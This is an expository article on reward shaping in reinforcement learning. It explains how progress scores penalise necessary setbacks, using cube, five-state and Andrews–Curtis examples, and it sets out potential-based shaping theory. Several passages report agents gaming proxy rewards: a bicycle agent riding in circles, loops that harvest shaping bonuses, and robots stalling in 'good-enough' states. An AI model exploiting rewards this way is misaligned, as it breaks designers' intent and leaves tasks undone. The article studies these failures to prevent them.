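# Proxy objectives that penalise temporarily harmful steps needed to reach long-horizon goals

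## How a progress score can punish a step that a good plan needs

A progress score rates how close each state of a task looks to the goal. A program that simplifies algebraic expressions can use the expression's length, and one that untangles knots can count the crossings in a drawing of the knot. Designers of artificial intelligence systems use such scores to train programs and steer searches because they can measure progress at every step, rather than waiting until the end to see whether the program succeeded. But some goals require steps that temporarily make the state look further from the goal. An expression may have to grow before its terms cancel, and a knot may need an extra crossing before it can be untangled. A score that penalises those steps can steer a program away from the plan its designer wanted.

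Whether a progress score punishes a necessary step depends on how the designer turns the score into a reward and how far ahead the program counts future rewards. Both are easier to see in a puzzle.

### A puzzle that has to get worse

Once some pieces of a Rubik's Cube are in place, a player generally has to move them again to place the others. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, observed that every published solution breaks up solved parts, at least temporarily, to solve more. Programs that learn to solve the cube without human help do the same. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, trained such a program and counted the three-move sequences in its solutions. The fourteen most common all consisted of a move, a different move, and then the reverse of the first.

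Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that trains programs by reward. The *true objective* is what the designer wants in the end, here a solved cube. The program that makes the moves is the *agent*, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or *episode*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

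Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps keeps about 35 per cent of its weight, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count.

A progress score for the cube might be the number of pieces currently in their right places. The *value function* instead gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there. A state can have a low progress score and a high value. For example, a cube two turns from solved can have more than half of its twenty movable pieces out of place, but for a player who knows those turns, its value is almost as high as a solved cube's.

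Korf tested how well progress scores match true distance from the goal on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states, few enough for an exhaustive search to find each one's distance from the solved state. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. Korf then tried four natural progress scores, including the number of pieces in the correct position and orientation, and the total number of moves needed to bring each piece home separately. None correlated positively with closeness to the goal. For almost every value of every score, the states that shared it were, on average, within 10 per cent of 8.76 moves from the goal. The exception was misleading, because the states that scored nearest to solved were farther from the goal than the average state.

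A *necessary setback* is a step that worsens the progress score but belongs to every route to the goal, or to the best one. Whether a step is a setback depends on the score as well as the task, so a different score can make the setback disappear. Korf's article gives an example from the blocks world, a toy problem in which a program stacks blocks. Early planning programs ran into conflicts because their subgoals listed only which block goes on which. If the subgoals also include having the bottom block on the table, a program can build the stack from the bottom up without undoing anything.

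The cube also has a score that need not get worse on the way to the solution, which is the number of moves left. Korf objects to it on practical grounds, because the only known way to compute it was brute-force search and the only way to store it was a table of every state.

### Why designers reward progress at all

The alternative is to reward only success. On the full-size cube, only one of about 4.3 × 10^19 states would then earn a reward. McAleer and colleagues point out that an agent starting from random positions might never solve the cube, and so never receive a reward to learn from.

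In simple cases, the delay can be analysed mathematically. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) cites an analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. If all the estimates start at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward, the time to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, the time grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The negative reward lowers the estimates for actions the agent has tried, which pushes it towards untried ones. Without it, the estimates stay at zero and the agent wanders until it reaches the goal by accident.

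Recent systems face the same obstacle when they start with almost no successes. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a video-generating model trained on puzzles with a reward only for complete success. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised its success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths, the rate rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. Partial credit for getting some of the structure right gave the model something to learn from before full solutions became frequent.

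A program can also learn to solve the cube without partial credit. McAleer and colleagues generated training positions by scrambling a solved cube, so some positions were always close to the reward. The program learned an approximate value function from these positions and, combined with a search, solved all 640 fully scrambled cubes in the main test. But this method requires a known goal from which the designer can work backwards. *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling* (2024) points out that a person holding a scrambled cube has no supply of nearly solved ones.

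So designers add intermediate rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the extra reward should help the agent learn without altering the objective. Rewards based on apparent distance to the goal can fail this requirement. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) says they may create artificial local optima or bias the learned policy. A *local optimum* is a state from which no single step leads to a better one, although better states exist further away.

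### An example with five states

In an example task with five states, the start has complexity 4 and the goal has complexity 0. One move from the start leads to a dead end of complexity 3 that an agent cannot leave. The other move leads to a state of complexity 6, then to one of complexity 5, and then to the goal. The step from 4 to 6 is a necessary setback because every route to the goal includes it.

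If the reward for each step is the drop in complexity, the dead end earns 4 − 3 = 1 and the longer route earns −2 + 1 + 5 = 4. The intermediate complexities cancel, so each total is the complexity at the start minus the complexity at the end. (Potential-based shaping, a method of adding progress rewards that leaves the best policies unchanged, builds on this cancellation.) The right plan earns more in total, but an agent that looks only one step ahead compares +1 with −2 and takes the dead end.

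A value function would correct the choice because, unlike complexity, it accounts for the rewards that follow a move. Under the policy that carries on to the goal, the state of complexity 6 has value 1 + 5 = 6, and the dead end has value 0. Adding the value of the next state to the immediate reward gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the dead end and −2 + 6 = 4 for the other move. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) relies on the general result that shaping with the optimal value function turns a move's one-step reward into its advantage, which is how far the move falls short of the best one available. Looking one step ahead is then enough to choose the best move.

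Now let later rewards count for less. With discount factor γ the longer route is worth −2 + γ + 5γ². It beats the dead end only if

5γ² + γ − 3 > 0,

which holds when γ is above about 0.68. At γ = 0.9 the longer route is worth 2.95 and wins comfortably; at γ = 0.6 it is worth 0.4 and loses.

Sowerby and colleagues call this kind of threshold the *subjective discount* of a reward. It is the smallest discount factor at which the reward yields the intended policy and continues to do so at every higher value up to the task's own discount factor. In their experiments, agents tended to learn faster from rewards with a low subjective discount, though the two were only loosely related. One experiment used a line of 60 states with the goal at the far end. Giving the agent the same small bonus at every third state made learning slower than giving no bonuses, whereas bonuses that rose towards the goal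 sped it up. The line contains no setbacks, so a poorly chosen progress reward can slow learning even where every correct step looks like progress.

Some designers add an extra penalty, c, for each unit of increase. The longer route contains one increase, of 2 units, so without discounting it earns 4 − 2c against the dead end's 1, and it wins only if c is below 1.5. The increase and the later decrease no longer cancel out, because nothing on the way down offsets the extra penalty. If c is above 1.5, an agent that looks further ahead still prefers the dead end.

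Another common design gives the agent a penalty at every step equal to the complexity of the state it reaches. The agent in the dead end then keeps receiving a penalty of 3 per step, while the agent at the goal receives no further penalty.

| Steps counted | Total cost of the dead end | Total cost of the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |

The longer route wins only if at least four steps count, one more than it takes to reach the goal. The dead end must also keep adding penalties after the agent gets stuck. If the episode stopped at that point, the dead end's total penalty would be 3 and the longer route could never win. With discounting and no limit on the number of steps, the threshold is again 0.68, because the two designs rank all plans alike. The discounted return from rewarding drops in complexity equals the starting complexity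 minus (1 − γ) times the discounted total of these penalties.

Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this type on the Andrews–Curtis problem, a search problem in group theory. At each step, the reward subtracted the length of the resulting expression, up to a cap of 10, and it added 1000 for reaching the goal. They chose the cap because it made training steadier, but it also lets an expression already longer than 10 grow further without increasing the penalty. In the five-state example, a cap of 3 would give the setback and the dead end the same penalty.

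Rewards used in practice can combine all of these ingredients. *RL Unknotter, Hard Unknots and Unknotting Number* (Dranowski, Kabkov and Tubbenhauer, 2026) describes an agent trained to simplify knot diagrams. The agent gained 1 for each crossing it removed and lost 1 for each crossing it added, with a further penalty of 0.5 per added crossing. Each step also subtracted 0.02 for every crossing still in the diagram and 0.05 for the step itself. Reaching a diagram without crossings added a bonus of 10, and the discount factor was 0.995. If we apply this formula to the five states, with complexity in place of crossings, the reward is 0.89 for entering the dead end and −3.17 for the setback. The complete longer route yields about 12.5 after discounting, or about 2.6 without the bonus. This reward therefore ranks the right plan first with or without the bonus, but an agent that looks only one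 step ahead would still choose the dead end.

### Three causes of the same failure

An agent can therefore reach the dead end for three different reasons, and an experiment that records only the failure does not show which one caused it.

The score may rank the good plan below a dead end. With an extra penalty of c = 2, the longer route scores 0 and the dead end scores 1. A perfect optimiser with unlimited time would therefore choose the dead end, and better training makes that outcome more certain.

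The horizon or the discount can also cut off the payoff. The plan would win if all its rewards counted in full, but the 5 at the end of the route shrinks too much at γ = 0.6 and is left out when only two steps count. The natural response is to count more steps. Shehper and colleagues note that a problem can't be solved if its solution needs more moves than the horizon allows, but also that long horizons are harder to train on. It becomes harder to tell which action caused the outcome, returns vary more between attempts, and there is more to explore.

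The remaining possibility is that the score ranks the good plan higher but the learner never finds it. Suppose the state of complexity 6 offers many further moves, only one of which leads towards the goal. The learner reaches the goal with probability p, and otherwise it is still at complexity 6 when the episode ends. With the plain reward for drops and no discounting, its average return from taking the setback is 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2. That exceeds the 1 from the dead end only if p is above one half. A beginner's p is far below one half, so nearly every trial makes the setback look worse than the dead end, and the policy can settle on the dead end before the learner has ever collected the reward of 5. The learner's estimate of the setback's value is correct for its current policy but far too low for the best policy.

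Remembering earlier states can reduce this last problem. *Greedy search*, which always extends the state with the best progress score so far, would also enter the dead end first. It would then return to the state of complexity 6 that it had kept on its list, and reach the goal two steps later. The detour adds one step in the five-state task, but a large problem may have more states that score well and lead nowhere than any search can exhaust.

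Someone who already knows a good plan can find out why an agent doesn't follow it by comparing the plan's total reward with the alternative's. If the plan's total is lower when its rewards are summed over its full length without discounting, the score is at fault. If the plan's total is lower only with the discount and horizon used in training, the cut-off they impose is at fault. If the plan's total is higher in both cases but the agent never follows it, the problem is probably in the search.

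*CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a scrambled Rubik's Cube and, in some runs, reported the change in a progress score after each move. With the cube described in text and at most four moves from solved, GPT-5 solved 75 per cent of the puzzles without a score and 65 per cent when the score counted correctly placed stickers. The ranking of outcomes can't explain the drop, because changes in the sticker count add up to their maximum at the solved cube, whatever the route. The horizon can't explain it either, because a four-move solution fits easily within the limits on each run. The remaining explanation is that the score interfered with the model's search for a solution. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the feedback may conflict with a strategy the model would otherwise have followed.

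The evidence is thin, though. All the pass rates are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each condition had twenty puzzles and that the difference was two puzzles. A score that counted finished faces raised the pass rate to 85 per cent, and when GPT-5 saw the whole cube as a picture, the sticker score raised its pass rate from 20 to 55 per cent. On cubes eight or more moves from solved, where setbacks ought to matter most, these 2025 models solved none, with or without a score.

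## Theory: which progress rewards leave the best plan unchanged

A designer who rewards progress must also decide how much to penalise steps backwards. Without a penalty, an agent can earn reward forever by undoing its progress and making it again. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

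Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a smaller version. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it moves forward and back. Without discounting, it gets more reward by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. A program that simplifies expressions could do the same by repeatedly lengthening and shortening an expression, if it were rewarded for reducing complexity but not penalised for increasing it.

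Penalising rises in complexity more heavily than equal drops are rewarded would stop the shuttling, but it would also penalise necessary setbacks. In the five-state example, where the longer route rises from complexity 4 to 6 before falling to 0, an extra penalty above 1.5 per unit of increase made the dead end the best plan. In Klassen's slides, the designer avoids both problems by deducting 3 for each step back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

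### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to each state s. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the task's own reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any choice of potential, subject to a condition on how episodes end, and the designer does not need to know how the task works.

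The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step has weight γ, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later state. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. If episodes end, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. In either case, the return of every plan that starts from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best plan remains the best and the others keep their order. A nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

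In the five-state example, suppose the potential is minus the complexity and the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, the extra reward along the longer route is −2 + 1 + 5 = 4. If the episode ends at the dead end, the potential there counts as zero, so the extra reward for entering it is also 0 − (−4) = 4. The longer route is better because it also receives the goal reward, for a total of 5 compared with 4 for the dead end.

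This result also holds with discounting. When the reward was simply the drop in complexity, the longer route lost to the dead end whenever γ was below about 0.68. With the shaping reward at γ = 0.6, the longer route's three steps earn 0.4, 3 and 5 in extra reward, which total 4 after discounting. Reaching the goal adds 0.36, so the longer route earns 4.36 and the dead end earns 4.

Suppose instead that the episode continues and the agent waits in the dead end forever. At γ = 0.9 it earns 1.3 for entering and then 0.3 for every step of waiting. The agent keeps collecting reward, as in the bicycle problem, but the discounted waiting rewards add up to only 2.7, so its total is 4, the same as on any other route. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a loop can earn positive shaping reward at individual steps, but no policy can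 raise its total by looping.

### The converse and its conditions

Ng and colleagues also showed that any added reward that is not a difference of potentials in this sense changes the optimal policies in some task. A designer therefore has no other safe choice without assuming more about the task.

Their proof needed every move to be conceivable, including jumps between distant states. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakened this requirement for discounted tasks that never end. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) The new proof requires only that if a state can lead to two different next states, the agent could have a separate action for each. Potential-based rewards are therefore still the only additions guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged when, for example, a designer knows that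 an agent in a maze moves only between neighbouring squares but doesn't know where the walls are.

The converse concerns rewards that must be safe across a whole class of tasks, so other additions can be harmless in a single known task. In the five-state example, an extra penalty of 1 per unit of increase is not a difference of potentials, yet the longer route still beats the dead end by 2 to 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. However, a designer usually can't tell whether a given penalty is small enough without already knowing the good plan.

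A designer can get around the converse by letting the added reward depend on what happened earlier in the episode. *A Unified Framework* describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that gives the agent a bonus and subtracts all of it before the episode ends, with the deduction enlarged to make up for discounting. The same method would seem to work in reverse for a necessary setback. The designer could penalise the rise, then cancel the penalty before the episode ends with a reward enlarged in the same way.

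Rewards with no guarantee can also work well in practice. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for small grid puzzles and revise them after short trial runs. On a puzzle in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3 per cent without added rewards and 97.6 per cent with the revised ones. But the first drafts often gave too much intermediate reward, which the agent could collect without finishing the task.

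### A test for loops

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, a paper on training agents for long visual tasks, proved a related result that gives a simple test for a progress reward. Let F(x, y) be the reward for a step that changes measured progress from x to y, where both lie between 0 and 1. They call F *loop-neutral* if the rewards add up to zero, without discounting, along every sequence of progress values that returns to where it began. Their theorem is that F is loop-neutral if and only if

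F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x)

for some function h.

If F has this form, the terms cancel around any loop. For the other direction, define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0. The loop from 0 to x and back gives F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 then gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

Unequal weights on rises and drops in complexity fail this test because the rewards around a loop don't cancel. If each unit of increase carries an extra penalty c, going up two units and back down gives the agent a net penalty of 2c. If the reward for a drop exceeds the penalty for an equal rise, the same loop gives a net reward.

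Clipping also fails, though less obviously. Suppose a designer limits the reward for any single step to between −1 and 1, perhaps to keep training stable. An agent that raises the complexity by 2 in one step loses 1. If it then lowers the complexity in two steps of 1, it gains 2, so each loop earns 1. Clipping also shrinks the reward for a large drop. In the five-state example, the final step from 5 to 0 earns 1 instead of 5, and the longer route's progress reward falls from 4 to 1, the same as the agent earns for dropping from 4 to 3 at the dead end.

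The designer can clip the potential h itself, because the guarantee holds for any function h. For example, the potential could be minus the length of an expression, with all lengths above 10 counted as 10. Changes in length above 10 would then give the agent no useful guidance.

Rewarding the current level of progress at every step fails the test too, because standing still is a loop that earns reward. Chen and colleagues' proof shows how such a reward can favour an agent that never finishes. Suppose the final answer accounts for a quarter of the progress and an episode lasts ten steps. An agent that completes everything else in the first step and then waits earns 0.75 ten times, or 7.5. An agent that advances by a tenth at each step and finishes the task earns 5.5.

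### Discounting and the end of an episode

The loop test does not account for discounting, so a reward can pass it and still change the best plan. Suppose the designer leaves γ out of the shaping formula and rewards each step with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the five-state example with a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.6, the longer route is then worth −2 + 0.6 + 0.36 × 6 = 0.76, which is less than the dead end's value of 1.

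In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed this mistake in robot training. They trained a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot had completed. They showed that, under discounting, rewarding the plain change in this estimate is equivalent to rewarding the robot for spending time in states where the task looks nearly finished. The robot can therefore get more reward by staying in such a state than by taking a risky step towards completion. On three real-world tasks, the average success rate was 85.0 per cent with the correct shaping reward and 41.3 per cent without it. Tan and colleagues report that the robots without it learned to reach "good-enough" states and then stopped making progress.

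Their system also shows that shaping preserves the best plan only as the task reward defines it. The robot received the success reward automatically whenever its estimated progress reached 0.95. If that estimate is too high, the robot earns the full reward for an unfinished task, and shaping does not correct the error.

A nonzero potential at the end of an episode causes a different problem, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can depend on where the agent finishes, and then it doesn't cancel when plans are compared. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, entering the first yields γ × 1,000 and entering the second yields 100 + γ × 10, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1, even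 though its original reward is 0.

Even a harmless-looking change of scale can cause this. Suppose the designer of the five-state task uses 10 minus the complexity as the potential, to get positive scores, and doesn't set it to zero at the end. At γ = 0.6, the leftover potential is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 for the dead end and 0.216 × 10 = 2.16 for the goal. The discounted goal reward adds only 0.36, for a total of 2.52, so the dead end scores higher.

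Grześ's solution is to treat the potential as zero at any state where an episode stops, even if it stops because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

### What the guarantee leaves to the learner

The theorem concerns which policies are best, but an agent still has to find them. In the five-state example, minus the complexity is a poor guide for that search. The best possible guide is the optimal value function, the value function of the best policy. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 0.81 at the start, 0.9 at complexity 6, 1 at complexity 5 and 0 at the dead end. The table compares the rewards at each step when episodes end at the dead end or the goal and the potential is zero at both.

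| Potential | Entering the dead end | Setback (4 to 6) | Next step (6 to 5) | Reaching the goal | Return from the dead end | Return from the longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Minus complexity | 4 | −1.4 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 4.81 |
| Optimal value | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |

The longer route scores 0.81 more than the dead end in every row, as the theorem requires. When the potential is minus the complexity, the dead end is worth 4 to an agent that counts only one or two steps, while the longer route is worth −1.4 over one step and −0.05 over two. Both agents therefore choose the dead end, and only an agent that counts all three steps chooses the longer route. Setting the final potential to zero makes the dead end more attractive, because entering it now earns 4 immediately, compared with 1 when the reward was the plain drop in complexity.

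The potential also affects how long learning takes. For example, a simple Q-learning agent might start with all its estimates of the return from each action at zero, replace an estimate completely after each new experience, break ties at random, and make a random move one time in ten. It would have to travel the longer route three times before the goal reward affected its estimates for the starting position.

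Without shaping, the two first moves look equally good until then, so the agent takes the longer route about half the time and learns the right choice after six episodes on average. When the potential is minus the complexity, the dead end looks better as soon as the agent has tried it. The agent then takes the longer route only through a random move, in one episode out of twenty, and needs about 50 episodes on average. If it never made random moves, it would choose the dead end forever. A shaping reward that satisfies the theorem can therefore make an easy task much harder to learn.

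*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for Q-learning and similar algorithms, adding a shaping reward based on a potential Φ(s) has the same effect on learning as starting the value estimates at Φ(s) without the shaping reward. This holds as long as the agent chooses actions based only on the differences between their estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the value of each state, which the agent has to correct through experience. If the potential is based on complexity, the agent starts by rating complicated states as bad and has to unlearn this.

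The optimal value function needs no correction. In the last row of the table, the setback brings no penalty and the dead end brings its full penalty immediately, so the agent learns the right choice after at most one visit to the dead end. But the designer has to know the good plan to write down these values. The value of 0.9 at complexity 6, for example, comes from knowing that the goal is two steps away. An agent that had the optimal values and could predict the result of each move would need no training.

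A rough approximation may still help. Klassen's slides describe the potentials that Ng and colleagues tested in grid worlds. In one grid, each attempted move had an 80 per cent chance of going in the chosen direction, and the potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. One potential for this task depended on how many flags the agent had collected, so it did not penalise the agent for walking away from the goal to fetch the next flag. A designer who knows the intermediate stages of a task can sometimes avoid penalising necessary steps in this way, without knowing the exact value of any state.

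Theoretical results on when shaping speeds up learning are more limited. *A Unified Framework* reports an analysis by Laud and DeJong based on the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than on the whole task. Measured complexity gives feedback after every step, but that feedback penalises a necessary setback, so the relevant delay is the time until the agent receives a reward that distinguishes the good plan from the bad one.

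### Potentials that change or come from a language model

Many recent systems learn the potential during training, so its values keep changing. According to *A Unified Framework*, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold. The reward for each step must use the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. The terms then cancel as before.

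It is easy to mismatch the potentials when a program stores past moves and trains on them again. If the designer updates the potential of the state reached but keeps the old one for the state left behind, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the fixed-potential formula at that moment, but the agent then learns from rewards that change with the potential. The theorem does not show how well it will learn from them.

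Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use this second approach. They ask a vision language model which of two images looks closer to the goal, and train a potential on its answers. After each update, they recompute the shaping rewards for all stored moves. Because mistaken answers should slow learning without changing the best policy, they can use smaller and less accurate models. They set the potential to zero at final states and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere, so the last step into the goal, which has a reward of 1 before shaping, always has a positive reward afterwards.

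In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) take the potential from a language model, which divides a task into subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. They argue that these ratings can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. They tested this on a three-state task with four sets of potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task's reward, and the best policy was the same each time.

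The check does not fully support their claim because it leaves a nonzero potential at the final state. In the task, moving forward twice gives a reward of 1 on the second step, staying at the start gives −0.1 each time, and γ is 0.9. With a constant potential of 1, the reported value of the best policy is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the leftover potential. With a constant potential of −3, moving forward has a value of 1.47 and staying at the start forever has a value of 2, so the best policy changes. Their ratings can't be negative, which rules out this example, but the designer still needs to set the final potential to zero for the theorem to apply.

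Changing subgoals can also change which plan is best. The formula rates both the old and the new state against the subgoal the agent was working on. After the agent completes that subgoal, the next step rates the same state against a new one, so the two terms for that state no longer cancel. An agent whose rating rises from 0 to 1 on each of three subgoals receives a total of 3, before discounting, and setting the final potential to zero removes only the last unit. A route with more subgoals could therefore earn more than a better route with fewer. The designer can fix this by rating the new state against the new subgoal, which makes the reward a true difference of potentials again.

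Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet tested whether their shaping reward speeds up learning. They switched it off in their training experiment because calling the language model roughly twice per step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

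## Experiments on a group theory problem where expressions must grow before they shrink

The shaping theorem identifies progress rewards that leave the best plan unchanged, but it doesn't show how often real problems contain setbacks or how much harder they make a search. Researchers can measure both using the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open question in algebra from 1965 that supplies any number of puzzles. In each puzzle, a program rewrites a pair of short words until only two letters remain. The number of letters is an obvious progress score, but some puzzles can't be solved without first making the words longer.

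### The puzzle

A *group* is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube. A *presentation* describes a group by naming a few basic operations, called *generators*, and listing sequences of them that have no overall effect, called *relators*. If the generators are x and y, and their inverses are X and Y, the relator xyXY means that doing x, then doing y, then undoing x, then undoing y changes nothing. A letter and its inverse cancel when they are next to each other.

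The *trivial group* contains only the operation of doing nothing. Its simplest presentation on two generators has the relators x and y, which means that each generator does nothing. Other pairs of relators describe the same group less obviously, for example xxyXY and yyxYX. A presentation is *balanced* if it has as many relators as generators. Andrews and Curtis conjectured that three kinds of move can turn every balanced presentation of the trivial group into the simplest one:

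- replace a relator with its inverse, by reversing the order of its letters and swapping each letter for its inverse;
- multiply one relator by another, by writing the other one after it;
- conjugate a relator, by putting a letter in front of it and that letter's inverse behind it.

The *length* of a presentation is the total number of letters in its relators. The table shows a solution to the example, with inversion and multiplication combined into one move where both are needed.

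| Move | First relator | Second relator | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | xxyXY | yyxYX | 10 |
| Conjugate the first relator with X | xyXYx | yyxYX | 10 |
| Multiply the second by the first | xyXYx | yx | 7 |
| Conjugate the first with x | xxyXY | yx | 7 |
| Multiply the first by the second | xxy | yx | 5 |
| Conjugate the first with X | xyx | yx | 5 |
| Multiply the first by the second's inverse | x | yx | 3 |
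| Multiply the second by the first's inverse | x | y | 2 |

The length never rises here. The example comes from *Distance Metric Ensemble Learning and the Andrews-Curtis Conjecture* (Krawiec and Swan, 2018), but the solution their program found goes through lengths 10, 12, 7, 7, 9, 9 and 5, after which the rest is easy. A rise in a published solution therefore doesn't prove that the rise was necessary, because another route may avoid it.

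### Why length is the natural score, and how badly it can fail

The goal has length 2, the shortest possible for a two-generator presentation of the trivial group. A program can compute length almost instantly by counting letters, and most moves change it. Shehper and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning study of this problem introduced the capped length reward described earlier, changed the moves to suit this score. Inverting a relator doesn't change the length, which gave their searches no signal and slowed them down, so they allowed inversion only as part of a multiplication.

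The score causes little trouble for short presentations. Miasnikov showed in 1999 that every two-generator presentation of the trivial group with length up to 12 has a solution. Havas and Ramsay found in 2003 that every such presentation of length 13 either has a solution or can be turned into AK(3), which is named after Akbulut and Kirby and has relators xxxYYYY and xyxYXY. Nobody has solved AK(3) or proved that it has no solution.

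The conjecture was still open in November 2026. *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples* (Fagan and McCammond, 2026) called a weaker version, the stable conjecture, "wide open, likely to be false". The stable version also lets the solver add and remove generators. *The stable Andrews-Curtis conjecture and thickenable presentations of the trivial group* (Lackenby, 2026) counts both versions among the most notorious unsolved problems in group theory.

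Some presentations have only enormously long solutions. Bridson (2015), in *The complexity of balanced presentations and the Andrews-Curtis conjecture*, proved this for presentations with four or more generators, and Lishak (2015), in *Balanced finite presentations of the trivial group*, for presentations with two. Shehper and colleagues summarise the results with a function Δ defined by Δ(0) = 2 and Δ(j) = 2^Δ(j−1), which gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. Roughly, a presentation of length k in these families needs at least Δ(⌊log₂ k⌋) moves, where the brackets mean rounding down.

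Solutions this long must also pass through very long words. There are only about 4^L pairs of words with total length L or less, and a shortest solution never visits the same pair twice, so a shortest solution that stays within length L can't have many more than 4^L moves. For k = 16 the formula gives 2^65,536 moves, which is 4^32,768, so a two-generator presentation of that length in such a family would have to grow to more than 32,000 letters on every route to the goal. These necessary setbacks can be arbitrarily large.

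AK(3) does not belong to these families. The formula would give 65,536 moves for a presentation of its length, while every solution that earlier search programs had found for other presentations had fewer than 1,000. Shehper and colleagues therefore warn against treating failed searches for a solution to AK(3) as evidence that none exists. In one such search, Panteleev and Ushakov (2016) found no solution in which each relator stays within 20 letters (*Conjugacy search problem and the Andrews–Curtis conjecture*).

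### Searching by length

Shehper and colleagues tested their programs on 1,190 presentations from a family that Miller and Schupp proposed as possible counterexamples. The first relator is XyⁿxYⁿ⁺¹, with n from 1 to 7. The second is X followed by a word of up to seven letters that contains x and X equally often. No relator could grow beyond roughly twice the length of the longer starting relator, so the total length could rise by 17 to 53 letters, depending on the presentation.

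The paper compares two searches, each limited to a million presentations per puzzle. Breadth-first search, which ignores length and explores everything one move away, then two moves away, and so on, solved 278 of the 1,190. Greedy search, which uses length as its progress score, solved 533. Most of its solutions never exceeded the starting length, and none exceeded it by more than 5 letters, although the longest solution had 344 moves.

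The rises are small because greedy search finds a solution with the lowest peak of any route available to it. Until the search reaches the goal, its list always contains a presentation from the route with the lowest peak, and it continues from that presentation before trying any longer one. Most of the 533 therefore needed no rise, and for the rest a rise of at most 5 letters was enough.

The figure of 5 applies only to the puzzles that greedy search could solve. It surprised Shehper and colleagues at first, but they then pointed out that the limit of a million would have excluded any presentation that had to become much longer. Before greedy search can cross a peak, it has to work through every shorter presentation it can reach, including those that don't lead to a solution.

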